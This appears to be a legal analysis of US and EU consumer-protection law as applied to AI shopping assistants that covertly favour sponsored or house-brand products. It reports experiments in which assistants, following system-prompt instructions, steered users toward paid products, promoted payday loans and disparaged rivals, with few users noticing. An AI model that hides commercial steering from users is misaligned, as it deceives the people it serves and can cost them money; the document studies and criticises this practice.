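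The general test still applies, but the result depends on where the conversation takes place. Someone who asks Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, may expect to hear about Amazon's brands. Someone who asks a general assistant has less reason to expect a sales pitch, especially for a differently named brand owned by the vendor's affiliate. The same system prompt instruction could therefore be lawful in one app and deceptive in another. A vendor's legal risk would be greatest if its assistant claimed to have compared the whole market when the vendor had told it to put the house brand first.

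In January 2013, the FTC closed a competition investigation into whether Google unfairly promoted its own services over those of rivals in its search results. It concluded that Google could plausibly justify the changes to its results as product improvements. Vendors will no doubt cite that decision, and it does show that a company may sometimes put its own services first. But the FTC was examining harm to competitors, and a deception case would depend on what Google had led its users to believe.

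### Unfairness

A practice can be unfair without creating a false impression, so the FTC could in principle bring an unfairness claim against a vendor that labels its steering but still persuades people, as the labelled assistant did in the book experiment. The FTC would still have to show that the steering causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that they can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it.

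Commercial steering fits an unfairness claim better than ideological bias does, because losing money counts as injury. Sayyed thinks unfairness is a poor fit for complaints about ideological bias because hearing a disagreeable answer generally isn't an injury. Payday loans would make a stronger test case than vacuums, since a single bad loan can seriously harm a borrower, and most assistants in the experiments promoted such loans when instructed to.

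A vendor would argue that users can avoid the harm by trying another assistant. Sayyed accepts that competition may help people who know how each system works, but adds that alternatives are not enough when the practice is hidden and hard to detect. Few users in the experiments detected the steering. Clear labelling would make the vendor's argument much stronger, and an unfairness case would then need good evidence that users could not protect themselves even after reading the label.

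The vendor could also argue that sponsors pay for users' free access. That is a real benefit, but an ad below an unbiased answer also brings in money. The extra revenue from steering should therefore be compared with the extra harm it does. Nobody outside the vendors has the figures to do this.

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research centre that is often sceptical of regulation, objects on constitutional grounds that the FTC is treating speech itself as an injury if the harm consists of hearing something inaccurate. It relies on *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming to have received military medals. The objection has force against a complaint that an assistant gives slanted history lessons, but less against a complaint that buyers lost money. ICLE itself lists fraud among the kinds of false speech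 that governments may punish.

### The July 2026 proposal

The FTC's most direct statement on steering came out of a dispute over state laws that require changes to "truthful" AI output. In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the FTC to explain when such laws conflict with the FTC Act. The agency responded with its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which it published as a proposal on 7 July and opened to public comment until 31 July. The Federal Register still listed the document as a proposal at the end of August, and no final version seems to have followed.

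The FTC holds that AI companies have told the public, openly and by implication, that their systems aim for "the best output possible given technological and resource constraints". It cites advertising as evidence. According to the marketing trade site PPC Land (2026), the examples include Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". The FTC also argues that consumers rely on these claims, citing a report that more than 90% of users do not check the answers they get. On this reasoning, a company that secretly steers its system towards an objective users don't expect has probably deceived them.

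The FTC does not treat hallucination as deception, so a model that invents a vacuum's battery life because of its technical limits is exempt. If the vendor had instructed the model to exaggerate the battery life, the same wrong number would fall within the proposal. Because the theory emphasizes deliberate design, it does not easily cover a manufacturer's flattering pages or an outsider's hidden instructions, unless the vendor chose to let them into the model's input. *The Luring Test* had gone further, warning firms about steering people into harmful decisions "deliberately or not".

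A vendor can avoid liability by telling users what it is doing, but under the FTC's standard, disclosure in the terms of service is not enough. A notice that appears once and is afterward found only in the fine print probably isn't enough either. The further the system departs from what people expect, the more prominent and persistent the disclosure must be. In a passage that Compliance Alliance (2026) reprinted, the FTC adds that companies must make clear that they are "prioritizing objectives different than those consumers requested or would otherwise expect". A line at sign-up about "trusted partners" would fail this test. The vendor would need to tell users about the payment each time the system makes the recommendation.

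All of this would apply to a shopping assistant that favors products in exchange for undisclosed payment, but the FTC's examples are about politics. The agency imagines a developer that trains a model to correct "historical injustices" in the facts, or one that sacrifices accuracy for "equity" to comply with Colorado's AI law. The law firm BCLP notes that all but one of the examples are hypothetical. When the FTC (2026) announced the proposal, it asked the public about experiences of "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends".

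The reasoning nonetheless applies beyond the examples. The passage that Compliance Alliance reprinted describes companies that might steer output "for various reasons", of which compliance with state law is only one. The FTC also says that motive does not matter, which Sayyed confirms is settled law. If secretly tilting an answer for the sake of equity is deceptive, it is hard to see why secretly tilting it for a 10% commission would be acceptable.

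The FTC's proposal concedes that users may expect a chatbot to balance "succinctness, clarity, relevance, accuracy and other objectives", in a passage quoted by IAPP, the privacy professionals' association. A vendor's best reply would be that "other objectives" include revenue, since everyone knows that free services have to make money somehow. But knowing that a service carries ads is different from expecting it to sell its answers, and the search letters relied on that difference. Revenue also differs from the objectives the FTC names, which all serve the user.

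The FTC might not bring such a case even if it could. The law firm newsletter *Wiley Consumer Protection Download* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court has allowed the president to remove FTC commissioners. The agency's priorities are therefore likely to follow the White House's more closely than before.

### What do consumers expect?

Sayyed agrees that secret steering can deceive, but thinks the FTC has assumed most of what it ought to prove. Slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" are puffery, the legal term for boasts that nobody takes literally. Different companies have said different things, so the agency cannot combine their slogans into one promise that binds the whole industry. The 90% figure shows that people rely on AI answers, but not how they believe those answers are produced. They might expect the mixture of accuracy, safety and tone that they get.

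The *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) argue that buyers can already choose between openly declared philosophies, since one company advertises "unfiltered answers" and another advertises safety. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) objects that the proposal identifies no false advertisement or deceived consumer.

These are good objections to the proposal as it stands, but most of them are weaker when the hidden objective is a sale. OpenAI's sentence about ads is too specific to be puffery. Vendors may compete on how cautious their answers are, but they can hardly compete on recommendations they have secretly sold. Small studies also provide some evidence of what people expect, though it is thin. Users of an experimental chatbot took its paid product mentions for ordinary suggestions. The FTC could cheaply improve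 on this evidence by asking a representative sample of users whether they think a seller can pay to appear in ChatGPT's answers.

The FTC could also demand information from the vendors. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it do so without accusing them of anything, and Sayyed recommends using that power here. The FTC used it in September 2025, according to PPC Land, to order seven chatbot companies to report on child safety and on how they make money.

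Sayyed notes that the 1983 statement calls for "special caution" about the materiality of some implied claims, because they are not presumed material as express claims are. The statement also suggests leaving products to the market if they are cheap, frequently bought and easy to judge, and he thinks many AI services may qualify. Assistants are cheap and people use them constantly, but their shopping advice is not easy to judge. The vacuum's owner never tries the four models the assistant didn't mention, and asking again doesn't help much, since assistants often change their recommendations without any commercial reason.

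Another obstacle, according to ICLE, is that vendors warn people not to trust their products. OpenAI states in its terms that output "may not always be accurate", and Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek use similar language in theirs. ICLE doubts that a reasonable consumer could read such warnings and still expect perfect accuracy. That is probably right, but the warnings help a vendor only against claims about accuracy. A warning that the assistant makes mistakes would not lead anyone to suspect that a manufacturer had paid for a recommendation, and if anything would make a strange recommendation look like an innocent error.

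Sayyed's strongest criticism may be that the proposal exempts certain safety refusals and cybersecurity limits without explaining why consumers expect those secret objectives and not others. The FTC concedes in a footnote that the line "may be difficult to draw". For commercial steering, the FTC could draw a reasonably clear line by asking whether the vendor or someone paying it stood to profit from the recommendation. Borderline cases would remain, such as an assistant that prefers shops with fast delivery and also earns a fee from them, but the FTC has handled such cases for years.

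### Limits on the FTC's authority

The proposal is a statement of policy, so even a final version would not be law. The three digital rights groups cite a case in which the Federal Communications Commission tried to enforce a policy statement on internet freedom against Comcast, a cable company that had interfered with its customers' file sharing. A federal appeals court threw out the order in 2010, holding that policy statements "are not delegations of regulatory authority". Sayyed argues that the FTC would have to go through a slow rulemaking procedure, with hearings and a full record of evidence, to bind the whole industry. The three groups doubt that even such a rule could set a national standard for AI answers.

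Techdirt cites the FTC's 1978 proposal to limit television advertising of sugary food to children as a cautionary example. The *Washington Post* called the agency a "great national nanny", and Congress cut back its powers.

None of this prevents a case against a vendor that sells its recommendations. The FTC pursued LendEDU without a new rule and could do the same here. The three groups opposing the proposal accept that ordinary deception law may reach a company that advertises one thing and secretly builds another. TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy group that also opposes the proposal, points out that when the FTC banned certain kinds of impersonation in 2024, it left out misrepresentations that were not material to a commercial transaction. A similar limit would not exclude steering a shopper towards a sponsor's vacuum, which is purely a commercial matter.

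### Why payment is easier to disclose than ideology

If an AI assistant's answers are protected speech, the First Amendment limits what the FTC can do about them. ICLE compares the answers to search results, which several courts have protected. In *Search King v. Google* (2003), a court treated Google's low ranking of a website as an opinion. In *Zhang v. Baidu* (2014), another court held that a Chinese search engine could leave out pro-democracy writing. The three digital rights groups rely on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), where the Supreme Court treated social media platforms' choices about which posts to show as expression. The ACLU (2026) says more cautiously that some uses of AI involve protected speech and others do not. The Supreme Court has not ruled on AI answers, and Justice Barrett raised AI as an open question in *Moody*.

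But the company had not sold the disputed ranking in either search case. Advertising is commercial speech, which gets less protection than other speech, and misleading advertising gets none. In *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983), the Supreme Court treated pamphlets about contraception as commercial speech because they were advertisements, referred to a product and had an economic motive. A recommendation that a manufacturer has paid for meets that description, and one for the vendor's own vacuum probably does too, but an unpaid opinion about vacuums probably does not. The payment therefore creates a duty to disclose and also weakens the vendor's claim that the answer is editorial judgment.

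Requiring a disclosure raises its own problem, because the government would be making a company speak. In the leading case, *Zauderer* (1985), an Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require that disclosure. Under *Zauderer*, a government may require a business to include "purely factual and uncontroversial information" in its advertising, as long as the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unduly burdensome.

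"The manufacturer paid us for this recommendation" easily passes that test. The statement is either true or false, it concerns the vendor's own dealings, and, like the disclosure about court costs, it supplies a fact whose omission would be misleading. A vendor that favours its own product could likewise say that it owns the brand. The FTC has long asked paid endorsers for this kind of disclosure under its Endorsement Guides.

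A disclosure of ideology is much harder to defend. The proposal would have a company announce that it puts some political aim ahead of accuracy, which the company may sincerely deny. The three groups say this amounts to forcing someone to profess a belief. They cite *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), in which the Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to abortion notices that California required clinics to post. They also cite a 2015 case in which an appeals court objected to making a company "publicly condemn itself". Sayyed, who is friendlier to the proposal, agrees that the FTC should ask only for accurate facts in the company's own words.

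The same distinction limits the wording a regulator can require on a commercial label. A regulator could probably require "sponsored" or the seller's name. It would have a weaker case for requiring "this assistant puts profit before your interests", which a vendor could reasonably dispute. The experiments suggest that the word "sponsored" does little to change what people buy, so the disclosure that most easily survives a constitutional challenge may also be one of the least effective.

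The three groups suggest a more informative alternative: requiring vendors to publish their system prompts. The prompts already exist, so vendors would not have to write a separate disclosure. The groups cite a 2026 study by Neumann and colleagues in which 89% of participants supported some degree of openness about system prompts. Publication would reveal an instruction to favour a particular vacuum, whether the brand belonged to a sponsor or to the vendor, but not a preference trained into the model or built into the vendor's product ranking.

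### State consumer protection laws

Every state has its own law against deceptive business practices, and many of these laws follow the FTC Act closely. State attorneys general enforce them, and in most states consumers can sue as well, which they can't do under Section 5. A state could therefore bring a case like LendEDU against a vendor even if the FTC chose to focus on cases about ideology.

The penalties can also be larger. Colorado's consumer protection act allows up to $20,000 per violation and counts each consumer or transaction separately, so a steered recommendation that reached a few thousand people could cost more than LendEDU's settlement. The state's new AI law, which the FTC attacks in its proposal, takes effect in January 2027. It is less relevant here because it covers automated decisions in areas such as jobs, housing and credit, and not advice about vacuums.

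Attorneys general have begun to explain how these older laws apply to AI. In April 2024, for example, the Massachusetts attorney general warned that misrepresenting the quality or reliability of an AI system violates the state's consumer protection act. The advisory covered companies' claims about their systems but did not address sellers who pay to appear in an AI system's answers.

The FTC's proposal seems unlikely to block state deception cases. In it, the FTC argues that federal law overrides conflicting state laws on AI, but the conflict it describes arises when a state requires a company to deceive its customers. A state law that forbids deception imposes the same requirement as Section 5, and ICLE notes that courts have generally let the two operate side by side.

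## Is an assistant's recommendation an endorsement that must be disclosed?

When a manufacturer pays an influencer to praise its robot vacuum, both can be liable if viewers aren't told about the payment. The same may be true when the manufacturer pays an AI vendor for a recommendation, but only if the assistant's answer counts as an endorsement. If it doesn't, the FTC can still apply the general deception test, but without its detailed guidance on who must disclose a payment and how.

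Most of that guidance is in the FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), usually called the Endorsement Guides. They explain how the FTC interprets Section 5 but are not binding, so if a vendor ignored them, the FTC would still have to prove that the vendor's conduct was deceptive or unfair. The examples in the Guides include film stars and bloggers, but no AI assistants.

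### Can an assistant be an endorser?

Under the Guides, a message is an endorsement if it promotes a product for an advertiser and consumers will probably think it expresses the views or experience of "a party other than the sponsoring advertiser".

Whether a message is promotional usually depends on payment. In one of the FTC's examples, a dog owner who buys a new food and praises it online is not endorsing it. The same owner would be endorsing it if the food came free through a programme whose members agree to write reviews. An assistant's recommendation is therefore not an endorsement if the manufacturer only wrote flattering web pages and paid the vendor nothing. It could become one later if the manufacturer prints "the AI's top pick" on its packaging. The manufacturer would then be in the same position as a film producer who quotes a critic in an advertisement, and would have to quote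 fairly.

It is harder to say whether consumers would take a paid answer as the view of someone other than the advertiser. A vendor could argue that an assistant has no views and no experience of using products. The Guides describe an endorser as an individual, group or institution, and software is none of these. They also require an endorsement to reflect the endorser's honest opinions, a requirement that fits a language model poorly. And people using ChatGPT know that they are talking to a machine, while the followers of a lifelike virtual influencer may not.

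But the definition depends on what consumers are likely to believe, whether or not they are right. In 2023 the FTC extended it to endorsers that only "appear to be" an individual, group or institution. One commenter found this ambiguous and suggested that the FTC name virtual influencers if it meant them. In the notice adopting the revision, *Guides Concerning the Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), the agency replied that the phrase also covers writers of fake reviews and "non-existent entities that purport to give endorsements". If an endorser need not exist, an assistant's lack of real opinions is unlikely to be a complete defence.

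Nolan's *Virtual Influencers Are Now Officially Regulated Endorsers* treats virtual influencers as endorsers unless they are mere spokespersons. National Law Review's *FTC Disclosures Still a Focus in Interactive Media* (2026) adds that a virtual influencer should not say "I love this coffee!", because it cannot have tasted any. On that reasoning, an assistant paid to recommend a vacuum could report what reviewers liked about it, but if it claimed to have enjoyed using the vacuum, the claim would be false even with a disclosure label.

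The FTC could avoid the puzzle by treating the assistant's vendor as the endorser. The Guides include an example of a website that ranks wireless headphones, and the FTC explained in 2023 that such a site "is endorsing the products it is reviewing". A company can plainly be an institution, and it can produce findings with software. The definition only requires users to think that someone other than the manufacturer is speaking, so the vendor would gain little by arguing that users credit the answer to the model or to the web pages it cites. Treating the vendor as the endorser seems the better reading, although neither the FTC nor a court appears to have ruled on an assistant's answer.

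A vendor that markets its assistant as a shopping expert would take on a further duty, because an expert endorser must have evaluated the product as thoroughly as someone with the claimed expertise normally would. If the answer implies a comparison with other vacuums, the expert must have made that comparison and found the endorsed vacuum at least as good. Labeling a recommendation as paid would not excuse the lack of an evaluation.

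### Payments, commissions and house brands

An endorser must disclose a material connection if a "significant minority" of the audience doesn't understand or expect it. FTC staff have rejected the argument that people already know bloggers earn commissions, because some don't. The argument that everybody knows free services have to make money somehow is no stronger. People may also expect one kind of payment but not another. According to the Guides, television viewers would expect a doctor who appears in an advertisement to get a fee, but not a percentage of sales, so the advertiser must disclose the percentage. Users may likewise expect ChatGPT to carry ads without expecting OpenAI to take a cut of the vacuum's price.

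The FTC would have to prove that point about users' expectations. When a commenter asked it to require marketers to show that their audience already knew about a connection, the FTC replied that it could not shift the burden of proof.

The example in the Guides closest to shopping inside a chat is a blog that reviews coffee makers. The blogger reviews them independently but earns a portion of each sale made through affiliate links. The blogger must still disclose this clearly, because readers might trust the reviews less if they knew about it. By the same reasoning, a vendor that earns a commission on vacuums bought in the chat should disclose it even if the commission doesn't affect the recommendation.

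Labelled ads below an independent answer raise fewer problems. FTC staff told a restaurant reviewer that clearly recognisable display ads need no further disclosure, but that a review could be deceptive if a restaurant got a better one by buying an ad. OpenAI's standard ad format is consistent with that guidance as long as its answers are, as it promises, independent of the ads.

When payment decides the recommendation, a general disclosure is not enough. In the headphone example, manufacturers pay for higher positions. The FTC considers the rankings deceptive even if the site never claimed to be objective, which goes further than its case against LendEDU. It also says that a notice that the site receives payments is inadequate, because the payments determine the order. A vendor that sold the top spot could therefore not rely on a line such as "we may earn money from our partners". The vendor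 might still argue that a label such as "the maker paid us to recommend this vacuum" would mislead nobody. The example doesn't cover a label this explicit, and the argument would hold only if users noticed and understood the label, which many people in the experiments did not.

The Guides apply less clearly to a vendor's own products, because an endorsement has to appear to come from someone other than the advertiser. A drug company's announcer who praises its pain remedy is not an endorser, since viewers understand that the announcer speaks for the company. Amazon could argue that users understand Rufus the same way when it recommends an Amazon brand. A general assistant whose vendor also owns a vacuum company is closer to another example, in which a trampoline manufacturer runs a review site that poses as the work of an independent institute. The FTC calls that site deceptive. It also regards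 a ranking as misleading if products rank higher because their sellers have a relationship with the site's operator, which is almost exactly what happens when an assistant favours an affiliate's products.

### Who would be liable?

In a paid placement, the manufacturer is the advertiser, and it can be liable for hidden connections and for its endorsers' misleading claims. In one example in the Guides, a skincare company hires an influencer, who claims without the company's prompting that the lotion cures eczema. The company is liable if it can't substantiate that claim. A manufacturer that pays for mentions in an assistant's answers takes a similar risk, because the model generates each answer anew and could include a claim that the vacuum relieves allergies. Under the Guides, advertisers should instruct their endorsers, monitor them and correct failures. A manufacturer would need the vendor's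 help to do this, because the answers go to users in private.

The vendor could be liable as an endorser, both for hiding the payment and for claims that it knows or should know are deceptive. If it argued that the assistant was the endorser, the FTC could try to treat the vendor as an intermediary. Advertising agencies, review brokers and "other similar intermediaries" can be liable for disseminating advertisements without the necessary disclosures. The FTC chose this wording after a commenter worried that the draft would cover companies with no part in the misconduct. It excluded firms that only provide production services, but a vendor that writes the answer and takes the payment does much more than that.

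### Disclosure in chat, in speech and in automated purchases

The FTC calls a disclosure clear and conspicuous if it is "difficult to miss" and ordinary consumers can easily understand it. An online disclosure should also be unavoidable. The FTC's examples of inadequate disclosures include a notice that appears only on an influencer's profile page, one hidden behind a link marked "more", and the faint text that a platform's built-in disclosure tool can produce.

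In a chat, a disclosure of a commercial connection belongs in the answer beside the recommended product, not on a settings page or in a collapsed list of sources. Culp, Harned and Rovai note in *FTC Outlines Five Don'ts for AI Chatbots* that FTC staff have warned companies more than once about unmarked ads in chatbots. A disclosure doesn't have to give the amount paid, but it must make clear what kind of connection exists. Phrases such as "Thanks to [Brand]" are often too vague, according to the National Law Review.

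It is less clear whether an assistant must repeat the disclosure when it answers follow-up questions. FTC staff tell influencers to disclose a connection in every new post, because viewers may not have seen the earlier ones. That reason is weaker in a private chat, where the same person has seen every message. But a buyer who returns to the conversation a week later may well have forgotten the disclosure, and repeating it takes the vendor very little effort.

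An assistant that speaks its recommendation must also speak the disclosure, at a volume, speed and cadence that ordinary people can follow. A label on the phone's screen would not help somebody who is cooking. If a device both speaks and displays the recommendation, it should do the same with the disclosure. In an example about a tennis player's television interview, a disclosure in the closing credits does not count as clear and conspicuous, so a spoken assistant should mention the payment together with the product.

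Labels can get lost when people share an answer. When a clinic reposts the tennis player's praise of its eye surgery, it has to add a disclosure if the original one doesn't appear clearly in the repost. A vendor's sharing feature should likewise keep the label attached. A user who copies the text into a message to a friend has no duty to add a disclosure, because the user has no tie to the manufacturer.

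An agent that buys the vacuum without showing any options is the hardest case, because there may be no message to label. The tennis player also wears a sponsor's clothes during the interview but need not disclose that contract, because nobody is making a claim about the clothes. If the agent later reports that it bought "the best match", it has made a claim, but by then the user has paid. A useful disclosure would have to come before the user approves the purchase or, if the user approves purchases in advance, when they set the agent up. The general deception test may suit this case better than the Guides, because a vendor that offers to shop on someone's behalf implies that it isn't working for the seller.

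### The 2024 rule on reviews

The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) is binding, unlike the Guides. Since October 2024, courts have been able to impose civil penalties for knowing violations, even on a first offence. The FTC's template *Warning Letter* (December 2025) gives the maximum as $53,088 per violation. But the rule is much narrower than the Guides. FTC staff note that it does not cover when influencers must disclose their ties to brands. An ordinary paid placement in an assistant's answer probably falls outside it too.

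The rule may apply when a vendor recommends its own products. A business may not materially misrepresent that a "website, organization, or entity" it controls gives independent opinions about a category that includes its own goods. Staff read this to cover more than review sites, and give the example of a company that awards its products a fake seal. It also seems to cover an assistant that a vacuum seller presents as an independent adviser, though staff have not addressed the point. Staff say that if the vendor expressly claims independence, disclosing the ownership elsewhere cannot cure the false claim. If the vendor only implies independence, a disclosure may be enough.

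The FTC's first draft would have barred businesses from ever presenting such opinions as independent. Objectors pointed out that this could cover retailers with house brands and companies whose affiliates test products in good faith, and the FTC narrowed the ban to material misrepresentations. A vendor may therefore recommend its own vacuum after a fair comparison, as long as it doesn't misrepresent who made the comparison.

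The same provision gives the FTC some power over generative engine optimisation. A manufacturer may break the rule if it publishes a supposedly independent vacuum comparison in the hope that assistants will cite it, even if it pays no assistant vendor. Disclosing its ownership on the page might keep the manufacturer within the rule. But an assistant could repeat the ranking without the disclosure, and the Guides do not require the assistant's vendor to restore it if the vendor has no tie to the manufacturer.

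Fake reviews can reach users in the same indirect way. Suppose a manufacturer knowingly buys 500 fake reviews, and an assistant then tells our buyer that owners love how the vacuum handles dog hair. The manufacturer and the broker who sold the reviews have both broken the rule. The assistant's vendor probably hasn't broken it if it neither bought the reviews nor sells the vacuum.

A shop whose own assistant summarises its customers' reviews is in a less certain position. The rule exempts businesses that merely host reviews, and FTC staff extend this to businesses that aggregate star ratings, but they don't mention written summaries. Staff do say that reviews become testimonials, and lose the exemption, when a business features them in its marketing. If a summary counts as marketing, the shop could be liable for praise it should have known was false. The Guides are broader, and warn advertisers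 against organising or editing reviews in ways that distort what consumers think of their products. That would cover a shop's summary that left out the complaints.

### The AI Advertising Disclosure Act

A bill that Representative Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, introduced on 25 August 2026 would make it unnecessary to decide whether an assistant can endorse anything. Magaziner (2026), in *AI Advertising Disclosure Act*, would require vendors to make a disclosure whenever a response:

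1. mentions or recommends a product, service or company under a commercial arrangement, even if the user did not ask for a recommendation;
2. gives general advice that a commercial arrangement has influenced, including by ranking brands or leaving one out;
3. draws on a system prompt, retrieval source or fine-tuning data that a third party supplied or funded under a commercial arrangement; or
4. contains an affiliate link or referral code.

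Under the bill, any exchange of money, data, privileged access or anything else of value is a commercial arrangement if it affects what the AI writes.

By covering omissions, the bill would fill a gap in the Guides, which are mainly about praise. Under the Guides, a paid attack on a competitor is not an endorsement, although it can still be deceptive. Yet the assistants in the e-book experiments also disparaged the alternatives. Under the bill, a vendor would have to disclose that a rival's payment had kept the mid-priced vacuum out of an answer.

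The bill would require the disclosure to name the kind of commercial relationship, appear with or before the relevant content, and be visible without scrolling. The disclosure would have to remain when a user saves, exports or shares the conversation. A voice assistant could not lower its volume or shift its pitch to make the disclosure less noticeable. The bill would also prohibit vendors from presenting sponsored content as the product of the AI's own reasoning, or from having an assistant deny a commercial relationship when a user asks about one.

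The bill would require each vendor to keep an internal registry, updated in real time, of third-party arrangements that influence its answers. It would also let users ask whether any response in a conversation was subject to such an arrangement. The registry could make this useful, since a language model with no record to consult might guess. The bill does not expressly require a truthful answer, although its heading for this duty is a "requirement to confirm". The duty to disclose applies only to responses, so it could also miss an agent that makes a purchase without giving one.

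The bill does little about a vendor's own products. A company that tells its assistant to favour a vacuum it makes has exchanged nothing with another party, so there is no commercial arrangement. A separately incorporated affiliate might count as the other party if money or data changed hands. Otherwise, the FTC would have to rely on the Guides, the reviews rule and the general law of deception.

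The bill may cover too much in other respects. OpenAI pays publishers for access to their articles, and an article obtained this way could count as a retrieval source that a third party supplied under a commercial arrangement. Read literally, the bill could require a disclosure on answers that no advertiser had influenced, and users would soon learn to ignore it. The provision on affiliate links applies whether or not the vendor has any arrangement, so it would cover links that an outside tool's operator inserted, even if the vendor earned nothing from them and didn't know they were there. The FTC would have 180 days after enactment to issue regulations, which could settle some of these questions.

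The duties would apply to anyone operating a consumer assistant with more than 50,000 monthly active users. The FTC could seek civil penalties for a first violation, and state attorneys general could also sue. Injured users could recover their actual loss or up to $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A court could triple the award for wilful or knowing violations. If a million injured users each proved one violation, they could claim up to $1 billion before any tripling.

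*Magaziner Introduces Bill to Require AI Chatbots and Search Results to Disclose* (Office of Rep. Seth Magaziner, 2026) lists two supporters of the bill, the National Consumers League and the National Association of Consumer Advocates. The bill seems to have made no progress since August, and neither industry nor scholars appear to have published criticism of it. Unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

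## How does European law on unfair commercial practices apply?

When a vacuum manufacturer secretly buys the top spot in an AI assistant's answers, the FTC has to show that the payment would matter to consumers. A European authority may not have to show this, because EU law bans some forms of hidden advertising regardless of their effect on consumers. But lawmakers wrote those bans with magazines and search results in mind, and no court seems to have decided whether they cover AI-generated answers.

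The main law is the *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD)*, which the EU passed in 2005 and amended in 2019. Each member state has written it into national law, and national authorities and courts enforce it. According to guidance from the European Commission (2016), the EU's executive body, member states may not adopt stricter rules than the Directive, even to protect consumers better. Financial services and property are exceptions. Germany therefore couldn't simply ban assistants from favouring their vendors' own vacuums, but it could adopt stricter rules for assistants that recommend loans.

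### Traders, decisions and the average consumer

The Directive covers commercial practices, meaning anything a trader does, omits or communicates that is "directly connected with the promotion, sale or supply of a product to consumers". The vendor and the vacuum manufacturer are both traders. Digital services count as products, so the vacuum and the assistant are both products.

A practice outside the blacklist of banned practices is generally unfair only if it is likely to change a "transactional decision", such as whether to buy a product, on what terms, or whether to keep it. In Britain, where the rules are very similar, the Competition and Markets Authority's guidance, *Unfair commercial practices* (2025), gives visiting a shop and clicking through on a website as further examples. Steering could therefore be unlawful even if the user never buys the vacuum.

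Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, has gone further by treating the choice to use a chatbot as a commercial decision even when the chatbot is free, according to PPC Land's *Italy forces DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI to warn users about hallucinations* (2026). If other authorities agree, they could challenge a false promise of independent answers because it leads people to choose one assistant over another, without having to show that it led to the sale of any product.

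The legal test is a practice's effect on an average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. The average consumer is a legal standard, not a statistical average, so the finding that most participants in the e-book experiments noticed no bias is useful but not conclusive evidence. If a practice targets a particular group, the standard is that group's average member. The same applies if a trader could foresee that the practice would distort the decisions only of an identifiable group that is vulnerable because of age, infirmity or credulity.

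An authority or court normally starts with the blacklist in Annex I of the Directive, which lists practices that are always unfair. If the practice isn't listed, the authority or court asks whether it is misleading or aggressive. If it is neither, a general clause still prohibits it if it falls short of professional diligence and is likely to distort consumers' behaviour materially. Professional diligence means the skill and care that consumers can reasonably expect from an honest trader. Authorities can order a trader to stop without proving intent, negligence or actual loss.

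### Five provisions on hidden advertising

| Provision | What it covers | Must a changed decision be likely? |
|---|---|---|
| Blacklist point 11 | Editorial content in the media that promotes a product for payment without making this clear | No |
| Blacklist point 11a | Search results that do not clearly disclose paid advertisements or payment for a higher ranking | No |
| Blacklist point 22 | Traders who pose as consumers or falsely appear not to be acting for business purposes | No |
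| Article 7(2) | Practices with a commercial intent that is neither identified nor apparent from the context | Yes |
| Article 7(4a) | Product searches across different sellers without an explanation of the main ranking parameters | Yes |

Point 11a comes closest to describing a manufacturer that pays for the top recommendation, but it applies only to search results, a term the Directive does not define. The definition of "ranking" is easier to meet because it covers the relative prominence that a trader gives to products, "irrespective of the technological means used". An answer that recommends one vacuum and mentions two others in passing gives them different prominence, so it probably ranks them.

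There are good reasons to treat such an answer as a search result too. Article 7(4a) describes a search as a query made with a "keyword, phrase or other input", which fits a typed question about vacuums for a small flat. The recitals, the explanatory notes that come before a directive's articles, name marketplaces, search engines and comparison websites as providers of search, but only as examples. The European Commission's *Key principles for comparison tools* (2017) similarly defines a comparison tool broadly, as any application that consumers use primarily to compare products, and includes comparison functions inside a larger service. ChatGPT's shopping feature might therefore be a comparison tool, even though ChatGPT as a whole is not primarily one.

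A vendor could find the opposite argument in a dispute between two Italian regulators. The communications regulator, AGCom, considered that chatbots work as search engines and therefore fell under the Digital Services Act, which it enforces in Italy. According to PPC Land, the AGCM disagreed, pointing out that chatbots generate text from what they learned in training, don't return lists of links, and also write poetry and solve mathematical problems. Part of this reasoning depends on web search being off. *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence*, published by GALA, a network of advertising lawyers, notes that in the DeepSeek decision the AGCM stressed that users could choose whether to use web search.

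The AGCM was classifying a whole service, not interpreting point 11a. If an assistant searches a product feed and shows three vacuums, it is hard to call them anything other than search results. An answer that comes from training alone fits that term less well. The result could be rather arbitrary, because the same paid sentence might be automatically unlawful when web search is on, but unlawful only after proof of its likely effect when web search is off.

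Point 11a also requires a payment "specifically" for higher ranking. Under the recitals, indirect payments such as a higher commission per sale count, but general listing or membership fees do not. If every shop pays OpenAI the same commission on purchases inside the chat, the commission by itself is probably not payment for ranking, but a manufacturer that pays double to come first is clearly paying for ranking. The case is less clear when all participating shops pay the same rate and the assistant ranks them above shops that pay nothing.

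### What counts as paying for editorial content?

If an answer isn't a search result, an authority could try applying point 11, which bans disguised paid articles. The Court of Justice of the European Union, which has the final say on EU law, interpreted the word "paid" in *Peek & Cloppenburg* (C-371/20, 2021). Two legally separate German clothing retailers share that name, and one sued the other over a feature in the fashion magazine *Grazia*. The feature promoted a shopping evening that the defendant had arranged with the magazine, and it used photographs that the defendant had supplied free of charge.

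The Court held that payment can be anything with an asset value, not just money, as long as there is a definite link between the benefit and the publication. Free use of photographs protected by usage rights can count. A manufacturer that gives a vendor exclusive data or discounted products in return for a recommendation has therefore paid for it. Even product photographs in a feed could count, but only if the manufacturer supplied them in exchange for favourable treatment. A manufacturer that only writes web pages for assistants to find has given the vendor nothing, so point 11 would not cover the vendor's answer.

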